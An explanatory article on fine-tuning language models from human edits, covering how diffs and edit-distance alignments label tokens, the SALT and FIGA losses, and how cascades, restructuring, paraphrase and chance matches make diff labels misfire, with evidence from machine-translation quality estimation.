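# Learning from heavy rewrites: when a text diff no longer shows which words were wrong

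## How does a diff turn a correction into a training signal?

Methods that learn from edits train a language model on the corrections that people make to its output. For example, a doctor might fix two lines of a visit summary that a model drafted, or a translator might correct a machine translation. Each correction produces a pair of texts, the model's original and the editor's rewrite. A diff compares the two and lists the tokens that the rewrite keeps, deletes, inserts or substitutes. Training can then make the deleted tokens less likely and the new ones more likely, which gives the model feedback on individual words from corrections that people had to make anyway.

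Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, defines tokens as the units of input to a language model, usually smaller than words. Working from left to right, the model uses the input and the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes those probabilities. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, takes a good text and raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn. It doesn't use bad text. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, also criticize it for counting an invented fact and a minor slip of grammar equally in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

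### One label for a whole response

Preference pairs bring the bad text in. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply these labels and a reward model learns to predict them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design: a language model with a small extra output layer reads the prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Its estimate of how likely a judge is to prefer the chosen response depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

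P(judge prefers chosen) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over many pairs, which raises the preferred text's score relative to the other's.

The reward model then replaces the human judge because, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people are expensive and a trained model can score any number of new responses. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. For each token, PPO multiplies the ratio of its new probability to its old one by an "advantage", an estimate of how much that token helped. But another model, the critic, has to work out all these advantages from one score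 for the whole response. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) notes that the procedure also keeps three or four models in memory at once.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, with this loss:

−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training, and β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The loss falls whenever π/π_ref for the chosen response rises relative to π/π_ref for the rejected one. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert reports that developers of leading models still widely use DPO and its relatives because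 they are simple, though reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better. Reasoning models are now trained mainly with reinforcement learning.

PPO and DPO both reduce the human judgement to one label per pair. In DPO each token still receives a different gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment), as Lambert points out, so Guo and colleagues slightly overstate their objection that a model trained this way learns that a response is bad but not what makes it bad. But the label doesn't show where the problem is, so the optimizer has to infer this from regularities across many pairs, which is harder when the two responses are nearly the same. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *SYNFAC-EDIT* that DPO then rewards many tokens in the chosen text while penalizing the same tokens in the rejected one.

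Edits cost less to collect than labels that people are asked to provide. Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, learn from such labels, one at the end of every step. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that users edit because they need the result for themselves, so a deployed system collects the data for free. An edit also shows where the editor found fault, provided one can work out from the two texts what the editor changed.

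### Lining up the two texts

The standard tool for that is edit distance, the smallest total weight of the operations needed to turn one sequence into another. "Keep" copies a token and has a weight of 0. "Delete" drops a token of the original, "insert" adds a token of the rewrite, and "substitute" replaces one with the other. These three each have a weight of 1 in the common Levenshtein version, but other weights are possible. Lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business use 2 for substitution and mention that other work uses 1. They also show that the method works on the words of two sentences as well as the letters of two words.

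Yao and colleagues give an example from a clinical note. The model wrote "patient takes one aspirin daily", and the user changed this to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Longer texts have too many possible sequences of operations to try them all, so the program uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of the problem first and builds on them. It makes a table with a row for each word of the original and a column for each word of the rewrite, plus an empty row and column to start from. Each cell holds the lowest cost of turning the words of the original up to that row into the words of the rewrite up to that column.

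To fill a cell the program needs only three neighbours:

- the cell above, plus 1 (delete the word of this row);
- the cell to the left, plus 1 (insert the word of this column);
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 0 if the two words are identical (keep) or 1 if they differ (substitute).

The smallest of the three sums goes into the cell. For the aspirin example the result looks like this:

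| | (start) | patient | doesn't | want | to | take | aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| patient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| takes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| one | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| aspirin | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| daily | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, 5. To recover the operations, the program traces a path back to the top left, stepping each time to a neighbouring cell that could have produced the current cell's value. One such path, read from the start, keeps "patient", substitutes new words for "takes" and "one", inserts two more words, keeps "aspirin" and deletes "daily".

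Other paths also take 5 edits, and some of them are worse for training. In the bottom right corner, all three neighbours tie. The step upwards leads to the path just described, which keeps "aspirin". The other two steps lead to paths that keep only "patient", replace each of the other four words with a word from the rewrite, and insert one more. These paths all have the same Levenshtein distance, so whether "aspirin" counts as an error can depend on how a programmer chose to break ties.

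Yao and colleagues use the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published in 1970 for comparing protein sequences. It fills the same kind of table but maximizes a score. In a common version, every match adds 1 point and every mismatch or gap subtracts 1. The algorithm then chooses the path that keeps "aspirin", which scores 2 − 5 = −3, over the competing paths, which score 1 − 5 = −4. The algorithm is global, so it aligns the two texts from the first token to the last, not just their best-matching stretch, and every token in both texts gets a label. Computing time grows with the product of the two lengths.

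Six alignments still tie for the lowest cost, because any two of "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" can replace "takes" and "one", in that order. None of them matches "takes" with "take", because that would leave "one" unmatched and raise the cost to 6. The choice among the six doesn't affect the training labels, since all of them mark the same words as changed.

### Labels, and two ways to count them

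Labeling each changed word 1 and each kept word 0 gives [0,1,1,0,1] for the original and [0,1,1,1,1,0] for the rewrite. Real systems label tokens instead of words, but the principle is the same. The flagged tokens are those in the original that the diff marks as deleted or substituted, which here are "takes", "one" and "daily".

The edit ratio is the share of tokens that changed, and it depends on whether the total is taken from the original or the rewrite. Three of the original's five words changed (60%), as did four of the rewrite's six (67%). These figures are close, but the two ratios can differ widely. In another example from Yao and colleagues, a user expands "Fish oil." to "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day." Ignoring punctuation, the edit ratio is 0% on the original and 71% on the rewrite. A pure deletion gives a positive ratio on the original and 0% on the rewrite. A statement that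 "10% of tokens changed" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which text was used.

The amount of editing can itself serve as feedback. Misra and colleagues assume that the more a user has to edit a response, the worse it was, and they set the penalty to zero only if the user changed nothing. This is a reasonable way to rank responses, but it again reduces the feedback to one number for the whole text.

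The diff gives "takes", "one" and "daily" the same label, 1, but the label on "takes" is easier to defend. The rewrite has "take", and a comparison of surface forms treats the two as different strings, no more alike than "takes" and "want". The patient is declining aspirin, so the original does go wrong at "takes", although the error is a missing negation and the rewrite keeps the verb. A dose and a frequency are a normal way to continue after "patient takes", and "one" and "daily" disappear because a note about a patient who refuses the drug doesn't need them. An innocent token is a flagged token that was not itself an error, given the text before it in the original.

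### The SALT and FIGA losses

Yao and colleagues call their method SALT, for sequence alignment (un)likelihood training. They developed it on notes from Abridge AI, a company whose software drafts medical documentation from recorded conversations, and had 1,279 edited summaries to train on. The method needs two losses for a single token. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token, based on the conversation and on everything before the token in the same text:

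likelihood loss = −log p

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

Minimizing the likelihood loss raises a token's probability p, and minimizing the unlikelihood loss lowers it. SALT applies the likelihood loss to kept tokens in both texts and to tokens that the user added, and it applies the unlikelihood loss to flagged tokens. Adjustable weights set how much each group counts. Mishra and colleagues later restated the whole loss as a sum over three groups: tokens that the alignment matches, unmatched tokens of the better text, and unmatched tokens of the worse text.

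FIGA, the method of Guo and colleagues, appeared in the same year. Here the editor was ChatGPT, which they prompted to revise the answers of a small model as lightly as possible, and Levenshtein distance supplied the alignment. The loss is:

L = − Σ (over the rewrite) w · log p + Σ (over the original) v · log p

On the rewrite, the weight w is α for an inserted or substituted token and γ for a kept one. On the original, v is β for a flagged token and 0 for a kept one. α and β are positive, and γ may be zero, in which case the model learns from the changes alone. (This β has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) Applied to the aspirin example, the two methods treat the words as follows:

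| Words | SALT | FIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept: patient, aspirin | likelihood | ignored (weight 0) |
| Original, flagged: takes, one, daily | unlikelihood | penalty with weight β |
| Rewrite, kept: patient, aspirin | likelihood | reward with weight γ |
| Rewrite, new: doesn't, want, to, take | likelihood | reward with weight α |

The two penalties respond differently to the flagged token's probability, p. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes those scores. Differentiating the two penalties with respect to the flagged token's score gives p for SALT's unlikelihood loss (with a weight of 1) and β(1 − p) for FIGA. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, SALT pushes the score down with a force of 0.9 and FIGA with a force of 0.1β. Once the probability has dropped to 0.01, SALT's push has shrunk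 to 0.01, while FIGA's has grown to 0.99β. FIGA's penalty also has no lower bound, because log p can fall without limit.

Either penalty works for a real error, but each has a drawback when the token wasn't wrong. SALT's penalty is strongest on the words the model gave the highest probability, which often include ordinary words in ordinary places. FIGA's penalty starts out weak on such a word but keeps lowering its probability long after it has become unlikely.

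### What the labels take for granted

Both losses treat a changed token as wrong and a kept token as right. They also rely on the alignment to recover the edits the editor actually made.

The first of these is the easiest to doubt, because a diff doesn't show why the user made a change. Yao and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether a user was correcting an error or following a personal preference, and say that future work should separate the two. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, have since examined the question on 30,000 patient encounters from a deployed note-drafting product. Some clinicians turn prose into bullet points or spell out abbreviations, and others do the opposite; the words they replace were not wrong. Added words pose a more serious problem. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that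 the model's inputs do not support. The clinician may have seen a recent lab result or talked to a colleague. Such an addition can be true, but the model could only have produced it by guessing, so a loss that raises the probability of those words trains the model to guess. Jeong and colleagues caution against assuming, as they say SALT does, that every clinician edit is fit to serve as ground truth.

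The assumption that kept tokens are right seems safer, since a clinician who signs a note has good reason to read it, but some of the surviving text was never checked. Yao and colleagues describe the surviving tokens as verified by the user, even though they gave their users no instructions and let them use the editing tool as they saw fit.

Yao and colleagues used alignment as a stopgap because their editing tool did not log keystrokes, so they had to reconstruct the edits from the finished texts. They warn that when there are many complex edits, the algorithm may pick out the wrong tokens, and training will then reward or penalize words that had nothing to do with the correction. Part of the problem is that the four operations can only go forward through both texts. If an editor moves a sentence from the end to the beginning, the alignment records a deletion in one place and an insertion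 in another, even if every word of the sentence was fine.

These worries are smaller when edits are light. If a changed word sits between long runs of unchanged words, there are few plausible ways to align it. The text before it is also nearly the same in both versions, so the editor's judgment of the word in the rewrite mostly applies to the original too. An editor who changes two words in a paragraph has probably read the rest and found it acceptable. The clinicians' edits used for SALT look light by this standard, since they changed an average of 6.17% of tokens, counted on the rewrite. Yao and colleagues also tried the method on reference summaries that people had written independently of the model's draft. Those summaries differ far more from the draft, and the researchers filtered the pairs before training.

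The average of 6.17% probably combines a large number of summaries that the clinicians left alone with a smaller number that they changed a good deal. The summaries are short. In twelve of the thirteen note sections for which Yao and colleagues report a length, the average in the edited data is under eleven words, and a single change in an eleven-token summary already comes to 9%. Only the changed summaries have flagged tokens to learn from.

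## How can one correction change most of the text?

A doctor who corrects one fact in a draft may have to change ten other sentences to match it. Editors also improve the order of paragraphs and reword passages that were already correct. As a result, a diff flags tokens that weren't mistakes. The causes are a changed premise, restructuring and paraphrase, and it helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one may not work for another.

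### A changed premise

Arithmetic gives the cleanest example. Suppose a model drafts an invoice for 12 units at $8 each plus 10% tax, but the customer ordered 15. The editor corrects the quantity, and every figure that depends on it has to change too. If each figure counts as one token, the labels look like this:

| Item | Original | Rewrite | Label on the original | Given the figures before it |
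|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 12 | 15 | flagged | wrong |
| Price per unit | $8 | $8 | kept | correct |
| Subtotal | $96 | $120 | flagged | correct (12 × $8) |
| Tax at 10% | $9.60 | $12 | flagged | correct (10% of $96) |
| Total | $105.60 | $132 | flagged | correct ($96 + $9.60) |

Only the 12 was an error. The other three changes are a cascade, meaning the editor made them only because the first change made them necessary. The problem is worse in longer invoices. When n figures are computed from a wrong quantity, the diff flags n + 1 tokens, but only the quantity was an error.

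SALT and FIGA would penalize "$96", making it less likely after "12 units at $8", where it is the right answer. The new token "$120" is correct in the rewrite, where it follows "15 units at $8", so the harm in a cascade comes from penalizing the original tokens.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give a prose example in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. Asked for the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, a model lists oxygen, silicon and iron. Iron is only fourth, so the editor replaces it with aluminum. The response also describes each element, and its last sentence says that iron helps form minerals and rocks and contributes to the planet's magnetic field and core. That sentence is true, but the editor still has to rewrite it to be about aluminum, because otherwise the answer would describe an element it no longer lists.

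Xu and colleagues, who use such edits to train a reward model, ask the editor to change only what needs changing. By the usual measure, the edit ratio, this editor followed that instruction. An alignment that keeps as many of the passage's 49 words as possible flags eight, an edit ratio of 16% on the original. Yet only one of the eight, the "iron" in the list, was a mistake, so a low edit ratio doesn't guarantee that the flagged words were wrong.

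A changed fact can also affect sentences that don't repeat it. In one test from *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), a draft paper describes a collection of 215 documents, and the editor has to change the number to 80. Someone who looked only for the number 215 would miss three phrases that the change also affects. "Medium-scale" must become "small-scale", and "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "a few hundred items" no longer fit.

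Kruthof generated the test papers from a list of facts, recording which sentences depended on which fact. Each of the 122 test items changes one fact, and on average 15.6 other sentences then need an update. About 65% of these sentences repeat the number itself. The average reflects how Kruthof built the papers, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary writing. To check real writing, Kruthof took 199 papers from April 2026 that present AI benchmarks or datasets and had a language model search them for descriptions that depend on a number, such as "large-scale" for a dataset of a certain size. It found at least one in 74 of them (37.2%). So this dependence is common in that kind of paper, though the search didn't measure how many sentences a typical correction would affect.

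In other cases, one change requires only a few more. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) collected 29,849 rewritten story endings. One worker changed the second sentence of a five-sentence story, and another then revised the last three sentences as little as possible to fit. For example, when Pierre dresses up as a werewolf instead of a vampire, a brown sweater suits the costume better than a black cape.

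Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, print another story from this collection. The narrator goes for a walk in nice weather, starts sneezing and has to go home because of allergies. In the new version it rains, and the narrator goes home soaked. A diff flags nine of the original ending's 30 words, among them "sneezing", "watery" and "allergies". None of the nine was wrong until somebody changed the weather. The other 21 words stay the same, and Girard and Piccardi say that the changes this task requires are typically very small and localized. A cascade is larger when more of the text depends on the changed fact, which may be only a few words in a story about a walk but is nearly every figure in an invoice.

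### Two standards of innocence

The sentence about iron was a sound continuation of the old text and would be out of place in the new one. Whether its words are innocent depends on which text one judges them against. The definition given earlier goes by the text before the token in the original. A second standard asks whether the token would be acceptable in the final text. Here is how the two sort the words of the iron example:

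| Words in the original | Diff | Correct after the old text? | Acceptable in the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iron" in the list | flagged | no | no |
| "Iron" at the start of the last sentence | flagged | yes | no |
| "is vital for forming many minerals and"; "contributing to the"; "and" | kept | yes | yes |
| "rocks" | flagged | yes | yes |
| "Earth's magnetic field"; "core" | flagged | yes | no |
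| "composition" | flagged | yes | yes |

Seven of the eight flagged words are acceptable by the first standard, but only "rocks" and "composition" are by the second. "Rocks" is acceptable because aluminum forms rocks too, and "composition" because the rewrite uses the same word earlier in the sentence.

The first standard is the right one for training that penalizes single tokens. The model computes the probability of "magnetic" from the words before it, which are about iron, so a penalty there makes the model less likely to state a true fact about iron. The second standard suits a person deciding what to revise. Kruthof's labels follow this second standard and mark every sentence that has to change once the fact has changed, even if the sentence fitted the original text well.

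If a note opens with the wrong diagnosis, the first standard counts the diagnosis as the mistake and excuses the treatment plan that follows from it. This could seem too lenient, since the plan is no use to the patient, but penalizing the plan would make the model less likely to recommend the treatment for the disease it actually treats. One could also fairly object that a good writer would notice the wrong diagnosis and correct it instead of carrying on. A diff provides no evidence on this, because the editor fixed the diagnosis and so never had to decide how a text with the wrong one should continue.

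Unchanged tokens have a milder version of the same problem, because a model's prediction of a word depends on the text before it. *Projected Distillation* (2026) measures how much training shifts the likelihood of one text relative to another, first over the full texts and then over the changed spans alone. The two texts are identical before the first edit, so the contributions of those tokens cancel exactly. The changed spans account for 94 to 95% of the shift, and the remaining 5 to 6% comes from shared tokens that follow an edit. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a related effect in news summaries scored by an older model, GPT-2 Large, where edits changed the scores of unchanged words after them, mostly within the next four tokens.

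These effects are small, which supports the usual practice of treating a kept word as the same word in both texts when edits are light. A heavy rewrite is a harder case because nearly every surviving word follows an edit, often by only a token or two.

### Restructuring

One missing token moves every later token by one place, so comparing two texts position by position would not work. *Beyond Replacement* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a block in parallel instead of strictly from left to right. Some of these models can correct a draft only by replacing tokens in place, so if the draft lacks one token, they may have to replace everything after the gap.

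Wang and colleagues add insertion and deletion, and take their training labels from an alignment of the two texts. The alignment keeps a longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other tokens in between. Between kept tokens, it pairs the leftover tokens in order, regardless of meaning, and marks any surplus for deletion or insertion. This works well for a missing token but not for a moved sentence, because the sentence's order relative to its neighbours has changed.

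The restriction comes from the method itself. In *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, Wagner and Fischer (1974) picture an alignment as lines joining symbols of one string to symbols of the other, and their definition does not let the lines cross. This rule makes the calculation fast. Either a line joins the last symbols of the two strings, or at least one of those symbols has no line, because two separate lines would have to cross. This leaves only three cases to compare, so each cell in the edit distance table is computed from only three neighbours. When two sentences trade places, the lines of one would have to cross the lines of the other, so the alignment can keep only one of the two sentences.

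Suppose a model writes these two sentences, and the editor swaps them:

- Blood pressure was normal at both visits since last March.
- She now takes one small white tablet every single morning.

The two sentences have ten words each and share none. Ignoring the full stops, a diff can turn the old order into the new by keeping the sentence about blood pressure, deleting the one about the tablet and inserting it again in front. That takes ten deletions and ten insertions. Keeping the sentence about the tablet instead also takes 20 edits, as does substituting all 20 words one for one. If each edit counts as 1, all three alignments have a distance of 20. The first two flag ten words of the original and the third flags all 20, although the editor didn't change any words.

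The choice then depends on the order in which the program tries the possible steps. Wagner and Fischer's program traces the path back from the end of both strings. At each step it checks for a deletion first, then an insertion, and takes the diagonal step only if neither fits. On this example it keeps the sentence about blood pressure and flags the ten words about the tablet. A program that tries the diagonal step first would flag all 20 words.

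Including punctuation makes things worse. If full stops count as tokens, each sentence has eleven tokens. Substituting every word still takes 20 edits, because both full stops stay in place, but deleting and reinserting a sentence now takes 22. This breaks the tie, and the alignment with the fewest edits keeps the two full stops and flags every word. This happens because the sentences are equally long. If one is clearly shorter, moving it takes fewer edits, and the diff flags only that sentence.

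Counting each substitution as two edits, as Wagner and Fischer do to find a longest common subsequence, solves this part of the problem. Substituting the 20 words then counts as 40 edits, while keeping one sentence still counts as 20. The Needleman-Wunsch scoring described earlier also favours keeping a sentence. FIGA is more exposed to the problem because it uses Levenshtein distance, which counts a substitution as one edit. None of these methods can keep the second sentence as well, so they always flag at least ten words that were not wrong.

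The model's mistake was to start the misplaced sentence where it did. Once it had written "She now takes", the rest was a reasonable way to go on, though one can argue that the whole sentence was partly wrong there, since the editor had some reason to move it.

Programmers have long known how to recognize moved text. *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves* (Tichy, 1983) gives the example of "abcde" becoming "deabc". A longest common subsequence finds "abc" and misses "de". Tichy's program finds both blocks. It starts at the beginning of the new text, finds the longest piece from there that appears anywhere in the old text, and repeats this from where that piece ends. On 1,400 pairs of successive file versions, almost all of them program code, it made the stored differences only slightly smaller than an ordinary diff did. Tichy concluded that moved blocks and repeated lines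 were too rare in code to save much space. That may not hold for prose, where writers often move sentences when they revise.

Tichy's problem is easier than the one training needs to solve, because his program may copy the same piece of old text several times. Standard edit distance with block moves is much harder to compute. *Edit Distance with Block Deletions* cites Shapira and Storer's proof that finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Programs therefore use approximations, including when they compute translation edit rate, a machine translation measure that allows shifts of whole phrases.

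The iron example includes a small case of restructuring. In the last sentence, "composition" comes after "contributing" in the original but before it in the rewrite. The alignment can keep only one of the two words, so it flags "composition" even though the editor reused it.

### Paraphrase

An editor may also paraphrase a sentence when no earlier change requires it. Suppose the model writes "The patient is not taking aspirin any more" and the editor prefers "She has stopped aspirin". The diff keeps "aspirin" and flags the other seven words of the original, though the two sentences mean much the same and nothing in the first was false. Such rewrites can bring the edit ratio on the original close to 100% without correcting any errors.

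Editors reword correct text even when told not to. Xu and colleagues asked Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to make minimal changes to an explanation of generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. Claude 2 changed "real or fake" to "real or artificially generated", and "image generation" to "generating realistic images". The diff flags "fake", "image" and "generation", though none of these words was wrong.

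The example also shows that it is hard to be sure an edit is only a paraphrase. Xu and colleagues present it as a case of editing words that may cause safety issues, so they seem to have seen a reason to avoid "fake". The same difficulty arises in clinical notes. "Not taking aspirin" and "has stopped aspirin" differ because only the second implies that the patient used to take it. In the example above, the words "any more" also imply this, but without them the editor's version would add information.

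In a cascade, a penalty on "$96" discourages correct arithmetic, whereas a penalty on "fake" after "real or" discourages only one of several ordinary ways to finish a phrase. If one editor always prefers the new wording, the editor may even want this effect. But when many editors have different tastes, some pairs penalize one wording and others penalize its equivalent, so the model learns little beyond noise.

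### Words that survive by chance

Heavy rewrites can also produce the opposite error, in which a diff counts a word as approved although the editor threw it out. This happens because English sentences share a lot of small words. If an editor deleted "The scan of the chest showed a shadow in the left lung" and wrote the unrelated sentence "The nurse at the clinic gave a vaccine in the right arm" in its place, a diff would match "the" three times and "a" and "in" once each. Five of the original twelve words, or 42%, would appear to have survived.

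The iron example also has chance matches. When every edit counts as 1, two alignments of the last sentence tie. One keeps "contributing to the" and a later "and". The other flags "contributing to" and keeps only "the" and "and", which it matches to words in a different part of the new sentence, so the "and" in "field and core" lines up with the "and" in "clays and feldspars". *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* cautions in the description of its own diff that repeated tokens can allow other alignments.

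Most chance matches do little harm. SALT raises the probability of kept tokens, and "the" after "The scan of" was a good choice anyway. It's more serious when the matching word carries the meaning. Suppose a model writes "Patient reports no chest pain", which is false, and the editor changes it to "Patient has no allergies and reports chest pain". The cheapest alignment takes four edits:

| Original | Rewrite | Operation |
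|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | keep |
| reports | has | substitute |
| no | no | keep |
| | allergies and reports | insert three words |
| chest pain | chest pain | keep |

The mistake in the original was the word "no". The diff keeps it because the rewrite contains another "no", which refers to allergies, and flags "reports", which was correct. An alignment that deletes "no" and keeps "reports" needs five edits, so the diff chooses one with fewer. Needleman-Wunsch scoring gives the same result. SALT would then make the model more likely to write "no" after "Patient reports" in a conversation where the patient did report chest pain.

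This is what Yao and colleagues meant by "rewards or penalties for wrong tokens" when they warned about complex edits. The five-word example sentence has both a misplaced reward and a misplaced penalty.

An editor can also leave an error in the text. Kruthof asked five language models to change one fact in a paper and update everything that depended on it. On claims that didn't repeat the number or use a standard label such as "medium-scale", the best model made about 70% of the necessary changes and the weakest about 15%. If such a model is the editor, a paper about 80 documents may still describe "a few hundred items", and a diff will count those words as approved. They were correct in the original, so training shouldn't penalize them there. But in the rewrite, training now rewards a claim that contradicts the number given earlier.

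Besides filtering the data, Yao and colleagues suggest recording the changes while the user makes them, although they expect this to add a lot of engineering work. Such a record would help with moves and chance matches, because it would show the editor cutting and pasting a sentence, or deleting one "no" and typing another. It would help much less with paraphrase, since a reworded phrase looks like any other replacement. It would be almost no help with a changed premise. Even a perfect record of the invoice edit would show only that the editor replaced $96 with $120, and the keystrokes would be the same if the model had got the multiplication wrong.

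## How often is the diff wrong, and what does that cost in training?

The best evidence on how often a word flagged by a diff is really a mistake comes from machine translation. Translators correct a machine's output, and a diff between the output and the corrected text (the post-edit) provides labels for training programs to find the bad words in a translation, a task called word-level quality estimation. For some translations, other people have marked the bad words directly without seeing the post-edit, so one can check the diff against their judgment.

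### The OK/BAD rule

A program labels the words by aligning the machine translation with its post-edit. It tags each kept word as OK and each deleted or substituted word as BAD, which means the same as "flagged".

Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) show in *INDICQE-APE* how mechanical this is. They assembled 126,754 translations in nine language pairs, most of them involving an Indian language. Many had a post-edit but no tags, so they applied the rule themselves to tag another 40,685 translations. To check their program, they recomputed tags that earlier projects had released, using only the translation and its post-edit. Of 633,988 tokens, 98.3% got the same tag as before. The Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.963.

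This number measures only how consistent the tags are. If an editor rewords a sound sentence, the rule tags the old words BAD on every run, so the two sets of tags agree even though both are wrong. Kanojia and colleagues also have overall quality ratings for most of the translations. They set aside a "signal conflict" category, which includes translations that people rated well above average even though the tags mark unusually many of their words BAD.

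Agreement was lowest for Malayalam, at 0.898. One Malayalam word can express what takes several words in English, so a wrong ending makes the whole word BAD even if the stem is right. The aspirin example showed a milder form of this problem in English, with "takes" and "take".

### What experts marked in the same sentences

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested the tags directly in *Rethink about the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*. They took German and Chinese machine translations of Wikipedia sentences, which already had post-edits and tags, and hired 11 people with degrees in translation to mark badly translated words. The experts saw the source sentence and the machine translation, but not the post-edit or the surrounding text. They were to mark anything that distorted the meaning or broke the target language's grammar, and to ignore synonyms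 and punctuation. The resulting dataset is called HJQE (Human Judgement on Quality Estimation).

| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the training set | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Tokens in the translations | 112,342 | 120,015 |
| BAD according to the diff | 31,621 (28.15%) | 65,204 (54.33%) |
| BAD according to the experts | 10,804 (9.62%) | 19,952 (16.62%) |
| Validation sentences with no BAD word, diff | 78 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 |
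| Validation sentences with no BAD word, experts | 468 of 1,000 | 499 of 1,000 |

These counts set a minimum for the diff's error rate. Even if the diff had caught every word the experts marked, only 10,804 of its 31,621 German flags would be real errors. So the experts accepted at least 66% of the flagged German words and at least 69% of the Chinese ones. About half the sentences had no errors, but editors changed nearly every one.

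Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap, the main one being that editors polish translations that are already correct. One translation correctly said, in Chinese, "I am so happy to be asked to speak here", and the editor changed it to "Being invited to talk here makes me so happy". The diff flags words because they moved or were replaced by a synonym. These are the same restructuring and paraphrase described in the previous section, here in sentences of about 16 tokens.

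The other reason, chance matches, has the opposite effect. When a clause is badly wrong, an expert marks all of it, but the diff approves the few words that happen to reappear in the correction. In one source sentence, a Cossack leader was "impaled on hooks", which the machine translated as "bumped on the hook". The experts marked the whole clause, while the diff marked pieces of it and approved the words in between. In the German validation set, 41% of sentences have three or more separate runs of BAD words in the diff's labels, compared with 6% in the experts' labels.

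The true share of acceptable words among those the diff flagged must be above the 66% minimum, because the experts also marked words that the diff kept. The share is probably higher still if a word counts as acceptable whenever it fits the text before it, since the words after a wrong verb may follow normally from it. A stricter judge would find a lower share, because the experts let clumsy synonyms pass, and an editor who could see the whole paragraph might have had good reason to replace a word that looked fine in isolation.

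The experts also agreed less than their final marks suggest. Two people marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, the sentence went to two others until a pair agreed. This gives clean data but hides how many sentences were hard to judge.

An error detector trained on diffs learns to predict what an editor will change, which is different from finding errors. For Chinese, Yang and colleagues trained one detector on the diff's tags and another on the experts' marks, then tested each on both. The first reached a Matthews correlation of 0.47 on new diff tags but only 0.22 on expert marks. The second reached 0.46 on expert marks and 0.24 on diff tags.

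They also tried heavier rewrites. To get more data, they took translations people wrote independently, treated them as post-edits of machine output, and computed tags for tens of millions of sentences. Training on these tags first and then on the expert marks lowered the German result from 0.263 to 0.248 and raised the Chinese result only from 0.386 to 0.391. The same data helped more after they corrected the tags by meaning.

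The evidence above covers translation systems from around 2020. Newer figures show a similar pattern but are harder to compare. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses one dataset in which post-edits changed 34% of the tokens and another in which annotators marked 5% as errors. The translations in the second dataset came from a much stronger model and included different languages, so some of the gap is due to better translation.

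### Do several editors flag the same words?

If flagged words were errors, editors of the same text should mostly flag the same words. Sarti and colleagues had six professional editors per language correct the same Italian and Dutch translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. They compared each editor's flags with those of the other five using the F1 score, which is 1 when two editors flag exactly the same tokens. The average was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for random flags.

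Editors also differ in how much they change. The lightest Italian editor changed 6% of the tokens and the heaviest 22%. For Dutch the range was 7% to 34%. For the same text, the heaviest Dutch editor's work would thus give a model about five times as many "errors" to train on as the lightest editor's.

For one sentence in the dataset, four editors agreed on where the problem was, but one of them also made changes that were a matter of taste. The source is a question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and the machine translated the phrase into Italian as "have to make an extra jump". One editor replaced this with an Italian idiom about somersaults, another with "take an extra step", and a third with "carry out further and superfluous steps". The fourth also fixed the phrase, but changed "people" to "iPhone users" and the opening "so" to "and so I wonder". A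 diff of that version flags the words for "people" and "so" along with the failed idiom.

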